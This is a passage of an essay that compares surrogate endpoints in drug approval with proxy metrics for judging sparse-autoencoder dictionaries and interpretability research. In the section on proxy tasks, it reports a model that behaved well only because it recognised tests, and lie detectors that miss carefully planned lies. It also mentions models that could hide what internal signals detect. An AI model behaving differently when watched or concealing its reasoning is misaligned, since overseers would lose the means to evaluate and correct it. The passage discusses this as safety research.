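When a new dictionary gains 0.02 on the proxy, the best guess is still that it is better, but it could easily be worse. Gaps of this size are common. At an L0 of 40, BatchTopK's explained variance was 0.02 higher than Matryoshka's, but Matryoshka did better on most other tests.

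If the interval were 0.05 on either side, the threshold would rise to 0.10. Few new designs improve explained variance by that much at the same L0, so the researcher could almost never skip the task on the basis of the proxy, even though its slope was positive. Real intervals also get wider towards the ends of the range, and the measured proxy gain has its own error, so the true threshold would be somewhat higher.

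Training more pairs makes the line more certain, but it narrows the interval only up to a point, because training changes that improve the proxy equally still differ in their effect on the outcome. The threshold also applies only to changes similar to those in the study, so an entirely new kind of encoder, as matching pursuit once was, would need its own test.

### Approving first and confirming later

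Drug regulators don't always wait for this kind of validation. In 1992, at the height of the AIDS epidemic, the FDA created accelerated approval, which accepts surrogates that are "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. If a company doesn't complete the required follow-up trial, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

In practice, confirmation can take many years or never come. In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that destroys the muscles, after a small trial showed a slight rise in dystrophin, a muscle protein. The FDA's scientific staff and its outside advisers had both recommended against approval. According to a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, the agency later approved three similar drugs based on the same marker, and no completed study had confirmed a benefit at the time of the memo.

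Drugs that fail confirmation aren't always withdrawn either. The Institute for Progress reports that cancer drugs approved on surrogates typically stay on the market, and insurers keep paying for them, even when later studies find no improvement in survival. These examples show that a follow-up requirement isn't enough without enforcement, though they don't show how often confirmation is late or missing overall.

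Insurers can sometimes demand evidence that the regulator doesn't require. Three FDA advisers resigned in protest after the agency approved aducanumab because it cleared amyloid. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, limited its coverage of drugs in that class approved on a surrogate to patients in randomised trials that measured real benefits. Dictionary users could similarly ask for task results before they adopt a new design, whatever metrics its paper reports.

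Few people have a reason to pay for validation. A company already selling a drug that was approved on the basis of a surrogate has little to gain from a study that might discredit the surrogate. The Institute for Progress adds that a validated surrogate helps a company's competitors too, and that universities reward new discoveries more than checks of old ones. Dictionary researchers probably face similar incentives. Someone who showed that explained variance predicts steering would help every group that trains dictionaries, but might get less credit than someone who invented a new architecture.

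How widely a surrogate is used also has little to do with the strength of the evidence for it. DCRI's brief compares two markers. A treatment's effect on the rate of kidney function decline predicts its effect on kidney failure very well across many drugs and patient groups, but the FDA has accepted this marker only in some settings. Cancer trials constantly use progression-free survival, even though it is often weakly associated with overall survival. The brief calls for a grading system that accounts for a surrogate's biological plausibility, the type of disease, whether the evidence is at the patient or trial level, and the strength of the association.

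The Federation of American Scientists wants the FDA to review its list of more than 200 surrogates every year and drop those that fail. A benchmark such as SAEBench could do something similar by publishing, next to each score, which tasks that score predicts and how well. Chanin's audit is the closest to such a review so far, and it recommends dropping two scores.

Accelerated approval makes sense when patients would die waiting for better evidence. It is harder to justify for dictionaries, since a designer can usually test a new one on probing within days, before publishing. A provisional verdict is more reasonable when the final outcome takes several years to observe, for example when the goal is to help people discover unexpected problems in models.

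### Steering research by tasks

Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by tasks from the start. They call the goal a "North Star" and the measurable task a "proxy task", because success on today's models is only a stand-in for making future AI systems safe. Success on a good proxy task would convince you that you were closer to the goal. They think reconstruction error fails this test, because they couldn't say what a lower but still imperfect error would allow anyone to do.

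The main example comes from Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, but this was because it had become good at detecting tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with detecting tests, the rate rose to about 8%. The task showed what the method was useful for and allowed a comparison with dictionaries, which did no better than this simple kind of steering.

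Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks can mislead too. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model openly writes that it should lie. The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every lie that a model planned more carefully. They recommend regularly looking for ways that doing well on a task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and changing the task when that happens.

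Joshi and colleagues think this is not enough, because success on a task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail elsewhere. One of their examples is dictionary probes that did well on familiar text and badly on unfamiliar text. They attribute the poor results to training data that didn't determine which latents should carry over to new text, and they want researchers to state and check the assumptions under which a result should generalise. This would make failures easier to predict, but some of the assumptions are hard to check in a real language model, and Joshi and colleagues describe the strongest kind of guarantee as exceptionally difficult to get.

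Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries instead that task scores will crowd out understanding. Methods that look inside a model take more work than methods that only look at its output. If both have to compete on the same task, only research that raises the score will survive, even if it teaches nobody how the model works. He thinks researchers should decide whether they want to understand models or improve a metric.

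*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that understanding might be worth the extra work because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working, for example on a new kind of model. A commenter on the post adds that using signals from inside a model to improve it encourages the model to hide what those signals detect. Another commenter replies that nobody could fully understand a system as complex as a language model, and that the pragmatic approach already aims for partial understanding.

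A task can still test understanding. Nanda and colleagues count auditing games as proxy tasks because finding a hidden goal requires some insight into the model. They also accept any falsifiable prediction that follows from an explanation. This answers part of Yogesh's objection, although an investigator can sometimes find a hidden goal just by talking to the model.

Tasks might be gamed, but they are still a better test than reconstruction and sparsity, which are further from the goal and which training optimises directly. CAST was also limited, since it counted deaths in a selected group over about ten months rather than following every patient who might take flecainide to their final outcome. Doctors still learned far more from it than from heart tracings.

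How researchers use a task also affects how easily they can game it. Nanda and colleagues describe a team at Anthropic, led by Jack Lindsey, that explores a model freely and uses tasks mainly to check its conclusions at the end. Lindsey is wary of focusing on them too much before then. Researchers who check a task every day will gradually start optimising for it, but they have little chance to fit their methods to its quirks if they consult it only once, after making their choices.
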